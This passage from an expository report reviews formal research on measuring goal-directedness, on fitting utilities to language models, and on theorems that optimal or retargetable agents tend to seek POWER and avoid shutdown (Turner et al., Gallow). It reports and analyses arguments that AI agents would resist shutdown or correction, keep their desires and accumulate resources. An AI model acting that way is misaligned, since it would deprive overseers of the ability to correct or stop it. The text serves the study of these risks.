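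Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar comparison into a probability. They start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can describe the same system either mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps what the system has observed and done to its next action. An agent is a system described by the utility function it pursues. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

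P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_d is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g is the same average over agents with different utility functions. Both averages allow for errors, so an agent that takes the best action most of the time still counts as an agent.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. The possible devices react to the cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, and there are more than 10¹⁴ such rules even without errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by over two hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The odds also clearly favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle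 took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36. They favoured the device hypothesis when the triangle followed the walls, which one might describe as wanting to avoid them.

That last result depends on the list of goals, which did not include "avoid walls". A longer list could have helped the agent hypothesis, but it would also have spread that hypothesis's probability over more goals. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave 92 per cent to the device hypothesis and 8 per cent to the agent hypothesis. Neither described the behaviour well, but the method has to divide all the probability between them.

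Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every computable device and every computable utility function, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. A device of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ). In one version, which also penalizes devices for computation time, they note that everything might look like an agent if every device can be rewritten as one. They suggest compensating by giving a utility function of length ℓ the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead. The observer chooses the size of this extra penalty, and the classification of borderline systems will depend on that choice.

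### Comparing predictions with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without a description length. They ask how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than blind guessing does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

MEG_U(π) = max over q of E_π[Σ(log q(action) − log(1/n))],

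where n is the number of available actions and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The predictor q must be a policy that reaches some level of expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure therefore covers agents of every level of competence.

In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility function gives 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The best predictor expects the mouse to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random would score 0.

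If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score for any function in a chosen class. Shah's problem returns if that class is too large. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for functions of its own actions, so it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by measuring utility over other things, such as the states of the environment. A robot whose twitching never changes its position scores zero for every function of its position, because an agent can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't affect. But if the class is too small and leaves out the variable that a strongly goal-directed agent cares about, that agent can get a low score.

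One of their experiments shows the same effect as Selten's Area. An agent in a four-by-ten grid had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, and the experimenters enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. An optimal agent's MEG for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies did well by accident. But when the class contained many possible utility functions over states, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path well. A high score for the best function in a class therefore doesn't establish that the agent was trained or designed to pursue that function.

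### Sensible and absurd accounts of the same agent

The formulas above all fix a relation between an agent's utility function and its actions, in which the agent usually takes the best action or does so with some randomness. People also make systematic mistakes, so Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy π exactly then looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

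One might hope that the most sensible pair would also be the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that three absurd pairs are always about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, together with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
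- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward.

The middle pair is Shah's construction for policies that depend only on the current state. The absurd pairs are simple because a short program can build any of the three from the shortest pair that produces π. It runs that pair's planner on its reward function to get π, then turns π into the absurd pair with a few more lines of code. In any reasonable programming language, each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair, so a preference for short descriptions can give the sensible account no more than a slight advantage.

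A preference for short descriptions also can't settle whether the twitching robot wants to twitch or wants to stay still and is perfectly bad at it. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and replace the planner with one that does for any reward what the old planner did for its negative, the policy stays the same and the description hardly gets longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong go further and conjecture that, for humans, the sensible pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may give different answers on different occasions, so the sensible pair would contain information that is not in the behaviour. These reasons support the conjecture but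 don't prove it. They apply less to a chess program that consists of a search procedure and a rule for recognizing a win. Its sensible pair might be as short as any other, in which case simplicity would not decide between them.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn what an agent's goals are, but less so for someone who only wants to know whether the agent has goals. Under MEG, for example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the function that rewards cheese, the same as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither performance is likely to be an accident, and they mention that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. This would assume that agents tend to get what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative and argue that humans must share some of them, because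 people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have applied both the economic test and utility fitting to language models. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. They asked it to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at randomly generated prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions, and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

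One mistake is enough to violate GARP, so they scored each set of 25 decisions by Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The CCEI is the largest number e between 0 and 1 for which the violations disappear when a bundle counts as affordable only if it costs no more than e times what the chooser spent. The shopper who bought 0.4 and 0.8, then 0.8 and 0.4, has a CCEI of 0.8, because the bundle she passed over each time would have cost 1.6 out of her budget of 2. A chooser who satisfies GARP has a CCEI of 1.

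GPT's choices were largely consistent in all four versions and scored higher than the human choices. With 25 budgets there are 300 pairs of decisions that might conflict, so the test is much harder to pass by chance than the example with a pass rate of 8/9. But a program could pass without choosing randomly or having considered preferences about meat or tomatoes. If it always spends half its points on each good, it satisfies GARP perfectly, because this policy maximizes the utility function u = xy.

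The model's scores also fell significantly when Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and when they offered eleven bundles from the budget line instead of the whole line. The first change did not alter which bundles the model could buy. If the model had a stable ranking of bundles, its choices should have been equally consistent under either wording, so the result is evidence against attributing the original scores to a general preference for certain bundles.

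Models can also be trained to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses 1 − CCEI as a penalty during training, a method that needs no labelled correct answers. If a model passes GARP after such training, that is much weaker evidence that consistent preferences arise on their own.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to fit utility functions to 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had each model choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

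For each model, they fitted utilities that vary randomly around an average. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the model should prefer x to y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, for instance, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

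This class of functions is very restrictive, with 1,000 adjustable numbers for 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the fitted utilities on comparisons left out of the fitting. Shah's function would fail this test, because the observer can write it down only after seeing the choices. The accuracy of the fitted utilities rose steadily with model size.

Another measure was how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. In the largest models, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that decided each of the three pairs by a coin toss would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles. The largest models are clearly not choosing at random. However, any fixed ranking avoids cycles, including one that puts outcomes with longer descriptions first, so this measure can't distinguish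 values from superficial habits.

Other tests in the study address that question more directly. Larger models valued gambles at closer to their expected utility than smaller models did. In 20 small scenarios, the larger models valued intermediate situations according to the final outcomes likely to follow, and this pattern disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities. A ranking by length of description would be very unlikely to produce these results. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities still do not explain a sizeable share of the answers.

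The fitted functions also gave specific results about the models' preferences that no theorem about the existence of a utility function could have predicted. GPT-4o's function implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Across models, utilities were moderately correlated with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI. This correlation showed no trend as models became more capable, but the correlation with coercive power became increasingly negative.

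How far the fitted utility functions describe the models' goals depends on how much weight one gives to forced choices between two sentences. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, and they interpret the pattern of forced choices as its implicit values. One could also take the denial seriously and conclude that the two kinds of question elicit different behaviour, much as GPT-3.5-Turbo became less consistent when the prices were worded differently. A utility function that fits the answers to one kind of question would then describe the model only for that kind of question.

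Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models, where Grace thinks the relevant preferences are. They trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity while it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, these predictors explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So these models contain the information needed to rank the outcomes, in a form that a linear predictor can extract. But a predictor can find information that a model never uses to decide. Ngo's objection would be harder to maintain if changing the internal activity also changed the models' choices in the way the utilities predict.

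## The view that most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues fix an environment, let the reward function vary, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They find that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. Fitting a utility function works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to a goal that would explain it.

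Shah co-wrote the paper with four others, which is consistent with his argument about the twitching robot because that argument concerned only existential claims. The paper also responds to critics who thought people worried about power-seeking machines were projecting human instincts onto them. Its proofs rely on symmetries in the environment, not on assumptions about instincts, and apply to agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe.

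### An environment without rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. Turner and colleagues remove the reward function and call the rest a rewardless MDP, which one can then combine with any reward function over states.

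The paper's first example has eight states. The agent starts at a junction with three exits, here called west, north and east. The north exit leads straight to ∅, a terminal state that the agent can never leave and that can stand for shutdown. The west exit leads through a connecting state to a pair of states, W₁ and W₂. The agent can stay in W₁ indefinitely but must leave W₂ at once, so it can either settle in W₁ or alternate between the two. The east exit leads through another connecting state to E₁ and E₂, and the agent can stay in either. Once the agent leaves the junction, it cannot return.

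The proofs describe a policy by the states it visits. The visit distribution of a policy π from state s gives each state a weight, which is the discounted number of steps that the agent expects to spend there:

f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s′ at step t).

With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that starts in W₁ and stays there gives W₁ a weight of 10. If it alternates between W₁ and W₂, W₁ gets about 5.26 and W₂ about 4.74. The agent's score is the sum of each state's weight multiplied by its reward, so choosing a policy means choosing from a finite list of visit distributions. The list has one entry at ∅, two at W₁, and three at E₁, where the agent can stay, move to E₂ and stay there, or alternate between the two.

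We can ignore entries that are never strictly best, such as alternating between E₁ and E₂, the two neighbouring states from the start of the report. Turner and colleagues call these visit distributions dominated. Alternating between W₁ and W₂ is not dominated, because if W₂ has a high reward, the agent can't do better than visit it every other step.

### How often an action is optimal

To measure how often an action is optimal, we need a distribution D over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action at a state is the probability that, for a reward function drawn from D, at least one optimal policy takes that action there.

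Suppose the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the discount rate is 0, the agent cares only about the reward of the next state. The three exits lead to three different states, so each exit is optimal with probability 1/3. If the agent instead maximizes its long-run average reward, it cares only about where it ends up. The probability of being optimal is then about 47 per cent for the east exit, 29 per cent for the west and 24 per cent for the north. Having more places to settle makes an exit more likely to be optimal only if the agent looks far enough ahead to use them.

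### POWER

Turner and colleagues base their definition of power on the philosophical idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest score that the agent can get from state s under the reward function R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over being in its present state. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average reward per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

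In the example with uniform rewards, the calculations are short. At ∅ the agent gets the same reward forever. The optimal value is R(∅)/(1 − γ), so the formula reduces to R(∅), and the average is 1/2. From E₁, the agent can spend every later step in whichever of E₁ and E₂ has the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. From W₁ it is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is lower than at E₁ because when W₂ has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

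One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with POWER at least as high on average, so POWER-seeking is always relative to an alternative action. A patient agent's POWER hardly changes when it makes a move it can undo. If two states can reach each other in one step and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

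POWER depends on D. If D assigns probability 1 to the reward function that gives 1 to ∅ and 0 to everything else, ∅ has POWER 1, the highest possible, and E₁ has POWER 0. Turner and colleagues' claim that E₁ usually has more POWER than ∅ therefore needs a definition of "usually" that does not depend on one choice of D.

### What "most" means in the theorems

The result relies on relabelling states. A permutation φ rearranges the same rewards among the states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions obtained this way. With eight states that all have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is likewise the set of all its relabelled versions.

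Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states or the optimality probabilities of two actions. Then f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" distributions when, for every distribution D in the class under discussion,

the number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) ≥ the number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′).

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit gets one ballot. The definition combines a universal claim with a count, because it requires that in every orbit at least as many members vote for f₁ as against it.

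The fork from the start of the report, with its end states Off, A and B, shows how the two parts fit together. If we draw u(Off) from between 0 and 2 and the other two utilities from between 0 and 1, Off is best with probability 2/3. Relabelling the end states gives an orbit of three distributions, which differ in which end state has the wide range. When A or B has it, Off is best with probability only 1/6. Staying on is therefore more likely to be best under two of the three distributions, but not under the one we started with. The theorem is about the orbit as a whole, so it does not establish whether any particular distribution in it favours staying on.

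If a distribution treats all states alike, as independent uniform draws do, relabelling the states leaves it unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so the count over the orbit reduces to a statement about that distribution. A distribution can also put all its weight on a single reward function, so the results apply to individual reward functions too. For any reward function, at least as many of its permuted versions favour keeping options open as favour the alternative.

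This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in two ways. Ties count for neither side, so a reward function that gives every state the same reward satisfies the definition with a count of zero on each side. An even split also satisfies it. To rule out equal counts in every orbit, Turner and colleagues prove separately that the reverse inequality fails, so the favoured side has the higher count in at least one orbit.

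The claims about most distributions also compare only two states at a time. E₁ has at least as much POWER as W₁ for most distributions, and W₁ has at least as much as ∅ for most distributions. But the two rankings may hold for different sets of distributions, so it does not follow that both hold at once for most distributions.

### The pairing proof

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with a different one that favours the larger set. Let φ swap the rewards of W₁ and E₁ and the rewards of W₂ and E₂. Take any reward function R under which W₁ has a higher optimal value than E₁, and write φR for the function after the swap. Then

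V*_φR(W₁) ≤ V*_R(E₁) < V*_R(W₁) ≤ V*_φR(E₁).

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption about R. The inequality on the right holds because an agent starting at E₁ can copy anything it could do from W₁. Staying in W₁ becomes staying in E₁, and alternating on the west side becomes alternating on the east side. After the swap, the copy earns what the original earned before, and any extra option at E₁ cannot lower the maximum. The inequality on the left holds by the same correspondence, since the agent could have earned as much from E₁ before the swap as it earns from W₁ after it.

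So whenever R favours W₁, φR favours E₁. Two different reward functions never have the same partner, because swapping again restores the original. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many functions that favour E₁ as favour W₁. The same argument works for distributions, with averages in place of single values.

Because the east side has an extra option, more reward functions favour E₁ than W₁. Suppose W₂ has a reward of 1, E₂ has 0.9, all other states have 0, and the agent is very patient. It averages about 0.5 per step from W₁ and about 0.9 from E₁. After the swap, it averages about 0.45 from W₁ and about 1 from E₁. Both versions favour E₁, so they add to its count without being matched by functions that favour W₁.

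Comparing exits instead of states takes more care, because an exit is optimal only if it also beats every other exit. The swap must also exchange the two connecting states and leave the reward of ∅ unchanged. Then, if going west beats both of its alternatives before the swap, going east beats both of its alternatives afterward.

### Results about actions and end states

Turner and colleagues turn this argument into general results. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at a state s. Its main condition is that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. A copy here means that swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a. The proposition then has two parts:

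- If the agent cannot return to s after a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions.

Both parts hold at every discount rate. If a also offers something extra that is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse claims fail at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The junction meets all these conditions when a is east and a′ is west.

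Real environments will seldom meet these conditions, because the copy has to match step by step. If the east corridor were one state longer than the west one, the visit distributions would no longer correspond. Theorem 6.13 avoids this difficulty because it applies only to agents that maximize average reward, for which the route does not matter. It uses recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. An agent that settles in E₁ has a share of 1 there, and one that alternates between W₁ and W₂ has a share of ½ in each.

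Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no state visited by D or D′ appears in any other recurrent state distribution that is strictly best for some reward function. Then, by the theorem, an average-optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′ for most distributions over reward functions.

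Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most distributions, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the given state. If it can reach at least two others, the reverse claim fails.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

The corollary is about where agents settle, and an agent may still pass through states where it does not settle. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most reward functions give it no reason to idle at that exact spot forever, but it may well cross the spot on its way elsewhere. An agent that enters a terminal state, however, never leaves, so if it tends not to stay there, it tends not to enter at all. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and in those environments average-optimal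 agents tend to avoid shutdown.

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze while chased by ghosts. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but drop the usual scoring. They consider a position where going left means immediate death, while other directions can lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most reward functions over the game's states, it is average-optimal not to go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

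The result concerns immediate death. Each "game over" state shows the final position of the game, so a player might survive for now in order to die later in a state with a higher reward. The corollary's relevance to shutdown also depends on how many terminal states represent shutdown. If shutting a machine down at different times left the world in different terminal states, shutdown would itself offer many options. The corollary would still apply to each of these states individually, but it would not imply that the agent tends to avoid all of them.

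Turner and colleagues nevertheless take their results to suggest that a misbehaving agent that maximizes average reward would generally prevent its designers from switching it off if it could. They also conjecture that optimal agents with discount rates close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close to 1. But they leave it to future work to connect the optimality results for average reward with those for high discount rates.

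### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER as an average of optimal values does not guarantee that optimal agents tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, the action leading to the state with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3.

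In a simple example, one action takes the agent to X, where it can stay forever or move on to Y. The other takes it directly to Y, from which it must go on to one of two end states, A or B. If the rewards of X, A and B are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of the three averages 3/4, while the higher of A and B averages 2/3. The agent can reach all three states by going to X first, but this is optimal only when X itself has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the best state is A or B, and going through X wastes a step.

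POWER is higher at X because it averages how much reward the agent can get, whereas optimality probability counts only how often a choice is optimal. Turner and colleagues also show that for most distributions the action towards X leads to at least as much POWER, but it is not true that for most distributions it is at least as likely to be optimal. The two tendencies agree when two actions commit the agent to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

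### Agents that do not optimize

All these results assume optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The definition of POWER makes the same assumption, which can lead to odd conclusions. Someone who buys a lottery ticket could follow a policy that picks the winning numbers, but we would not normally say she has the power to win.

Turner and colleagues use an example to show that POWER, which assumes an optimal agent, can overstate what a learning agent can achieve. The agent has an enormous number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In a second state, there are three possible end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has POWER 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that explores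 at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the second state offers it only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average. They therefore also define a version of POWER relative to the policies that an agent knows how to find.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality from the theorems. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The pairing argument still holds, because it relies only on this property.

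Their main illustration simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying to the ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. A utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order, so there are six possible utility functions. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives under four decision rules. The maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimizer picks the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann rule picks each outcome with probability proportional to e to the power of its utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

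| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximizer survives under four of the six functions. So does the minimizer, although it does the opposite of what its utility function favours. The Boltzmann rule makes survival more likely than death in the same four cases as the maximizer. The satisficer makes survival more likely in only two cases and equally likely as death in the other four. It still meets the definition of a tendency, because death is never the more likely outcome.

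Averaged over the six functions, the probability of survival is 2/3 for all four rules. If a rule depends only on utilities, it makes no difference which outcome is called "death", so each outcome gets the same total probability over the whole orbit. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so the probability of survival is 2/3. A rule that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes uniformly at random gives the same probability. In this example, the tendency to survive comes from how many outcomes involve survival and how many involve death, and does not depend on how well the agent pursues its goal.

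Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged. This covers an agent that draws several options at random and takes the best, and a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. The parameter need not be a goal. For example, one of their rules takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing the parameter never changes its choice.

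### How large the majority is

The pairing argument guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues asked whether the share favouring the larger set grows when there are many ways to match the smaller set with part of the larger one, and Turner and Tadepalli show that it does.

A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every parameter that favours A, there are n permutations that each produce a parameter favouring B. The new parameters must be allowed inputs to the rule, and no parameter reached by one permutation may be reached by another. The n permutations therefore produce n separate groups of parameters that favour B, each as large as the set that favours A. So at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A, and at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favours B or is indifferent.

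In the Pac-Man table, n is 2. The two utility functions that make death best are in the first two rows. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns them into the functions in the third and fifth rows. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns them into the functions in the sixth and fourth rows. This gives four different functions, twice as many as we started with.

The same reasoning improves the result for the junction. Besides ∅, the agent can settle in W₁, E₁ or E₂. The original paper showed that avoiding ∅ is average-optimal for at least half of the orbit of every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to at least three quarters by using three permutations, each of which swaps ∅ with one of the other three states. With independent uniform rewards, the figure is about 76 per cent, slightly above the bound because the agent can also alternate between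 W₁ and W₂.

In larger environments the bound can become extreme. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. The number depends on how finely the model divides the game into states, and on whether the functions assign numbers to states or to whole histories.

### Actions, outcomes and the ability to reach them

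The prediction depends on what a rule can be retargeted towards. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The player has five actions at the start, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four actions for at least four fifths of each orbit, so it tends to die. An agent that chooses according to long-run outcomes tends to climb down, because survival gives it more outcomes to choose from. Both agents tend towards the larger set, which is a set of actions for the first agent and of outcomes for the second.

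Retargeting over outcomes also requires some competence. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that maximizes the reward of whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps tends to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it than inside. A training method that cannot get an agent out of the room shows no such tendency. The learning algorithm DQN scored zero on this game and never picked up the first key. Changing the rewards for keys, swords and other items would not change what it learned, because it would never receive them.

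A better method can be retargeted. Suppose it can explore three more rooms and reach a sword, and every item has a different positive reward. If the key is worth more than the sword, the trained agent may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards then sends it out to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be easier to retarget in general, because training methods are useful when developers can direct them at many different tasks. They therefore speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function.

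They do not claim to have proved that such agents will exist. Their results do not apply if an agent's decisions are not retargetable, and are no cause for concern if its goals match human interests. They consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if it can be retargeted only over immediate actions. They also do not see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

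Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which combines both papers, goes further and concludes that because most possible goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems provide the count behind this claim, but "probably" also requires a prior over goals, which they do not provide. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but replied that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

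## The view that randomly chosen goals favour power only weakly

The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not specify a prior over goals. Two philosophers have tried to define what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals, and have worked out what the agent would probably do in that case. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that random goals bias an agent's choices, but that the bias supports only one of the means on Bostrom's list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of Bostrom's thesis, but argues that the thesis often yields no prediction.

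### Gallow's model of random desires

Gallow describes the desires of his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, by a function D that assigns a number to each possible world. A world here is a complete history, including what Sia does and what happens after she is gone, so her desires can be well satisfied in worlds where she dies early. He assumes finitely many worlds. Two different acts never lead to the same world, because the world includes the act. Gallow wants this feature because a real agent may care about what it does along the way. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to pause to seize resources.

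He says that Sia's desires are "sampled randomly" when our probabilities for them meet four conditions:

- Continuity: D(W) has a continuous distribution for each world W, so exact ties have probability zero.
- Equal means: we expect the same value, μ, for every world.
- Symmetry: D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Independence: learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values others.

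One of his results needs the stronger assumption that all the values come from the same normal distribution.

Sia maximizes expected utility, weighting each D(W) by P_A(W), the probability of world W supposing she does act A. Gallow first proves that for every act there are infinitely many desires that make it the only best one. This is an existential claim much like Shah's, and Gallow agrees that it does not count against Bostrom.

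His main result about likelihood is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. The argument pairs each set of desires with its mirror image, in which every D(W) becomes 2μ − D(W). Mirroring reverses Sia's preference between the two acts, and by symmetry and independence the mirrored desires are as probable as the originals.

With only two acts, then, random desires favour neither. With three or more, an act has to beat every rival to be best, and it beats any one rival with probability 1/2, so its probability of being best is at most 1/2. Gallow proves a lower bound of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n acts, which is 1/4 for three acts and 1/8 for four. In the fork with end states Off, A and B, switching off is therefore best with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and staying on with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4. The exact probabilities depend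 on how widely the value of each history might vary, which the four conditions do not specify. If all three values have the same distribution, staying on is best with probability 2/3.

### Leaving less to chance

An expected utility is a weighted average, and an average of many independent numbers seldom lies far from the mean. An act that might lead to any of many worlds will therefore rarely have a very high or very low expected utility. If Sia's desires come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has standard deviation

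σ × √(sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds).

The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, and it shrinks as the act spreads its probability over more worlds.

Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another to either of two worlds with equal probability, and a third to any of four with equal probability. The square roots of the sums of their squared probabilities are 1, 0.71 and 0.5. Between any two of these acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, but their probabilities of being the best of the three are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow gives the same percentages for his own three-act example. The act with the certain result is also the most likely to be the worst, because its expected utility has the widest spread and so is more likely to be either the highest or the lowest.

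Gallow sees no general link between this bias and the means on Bostrom's list. Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she cannot foresee what she will choose afterwards. Staying alive might also leave more to chance if she is a new and disruptive kind of agent. Trying to eliminate humans could leave more to chance than the alternatives, because the result would depend on how humans responded, even if a world without them would be more predictable.

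### Keeping desires and keeping options

Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Three histories are possible: she changes her desires and gets a, she keeps them and gets a, or she keeps them and gets b. Changing is best only if she values the first history most. If the values are identically distributed, the calculation is the same as for the fork, and she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

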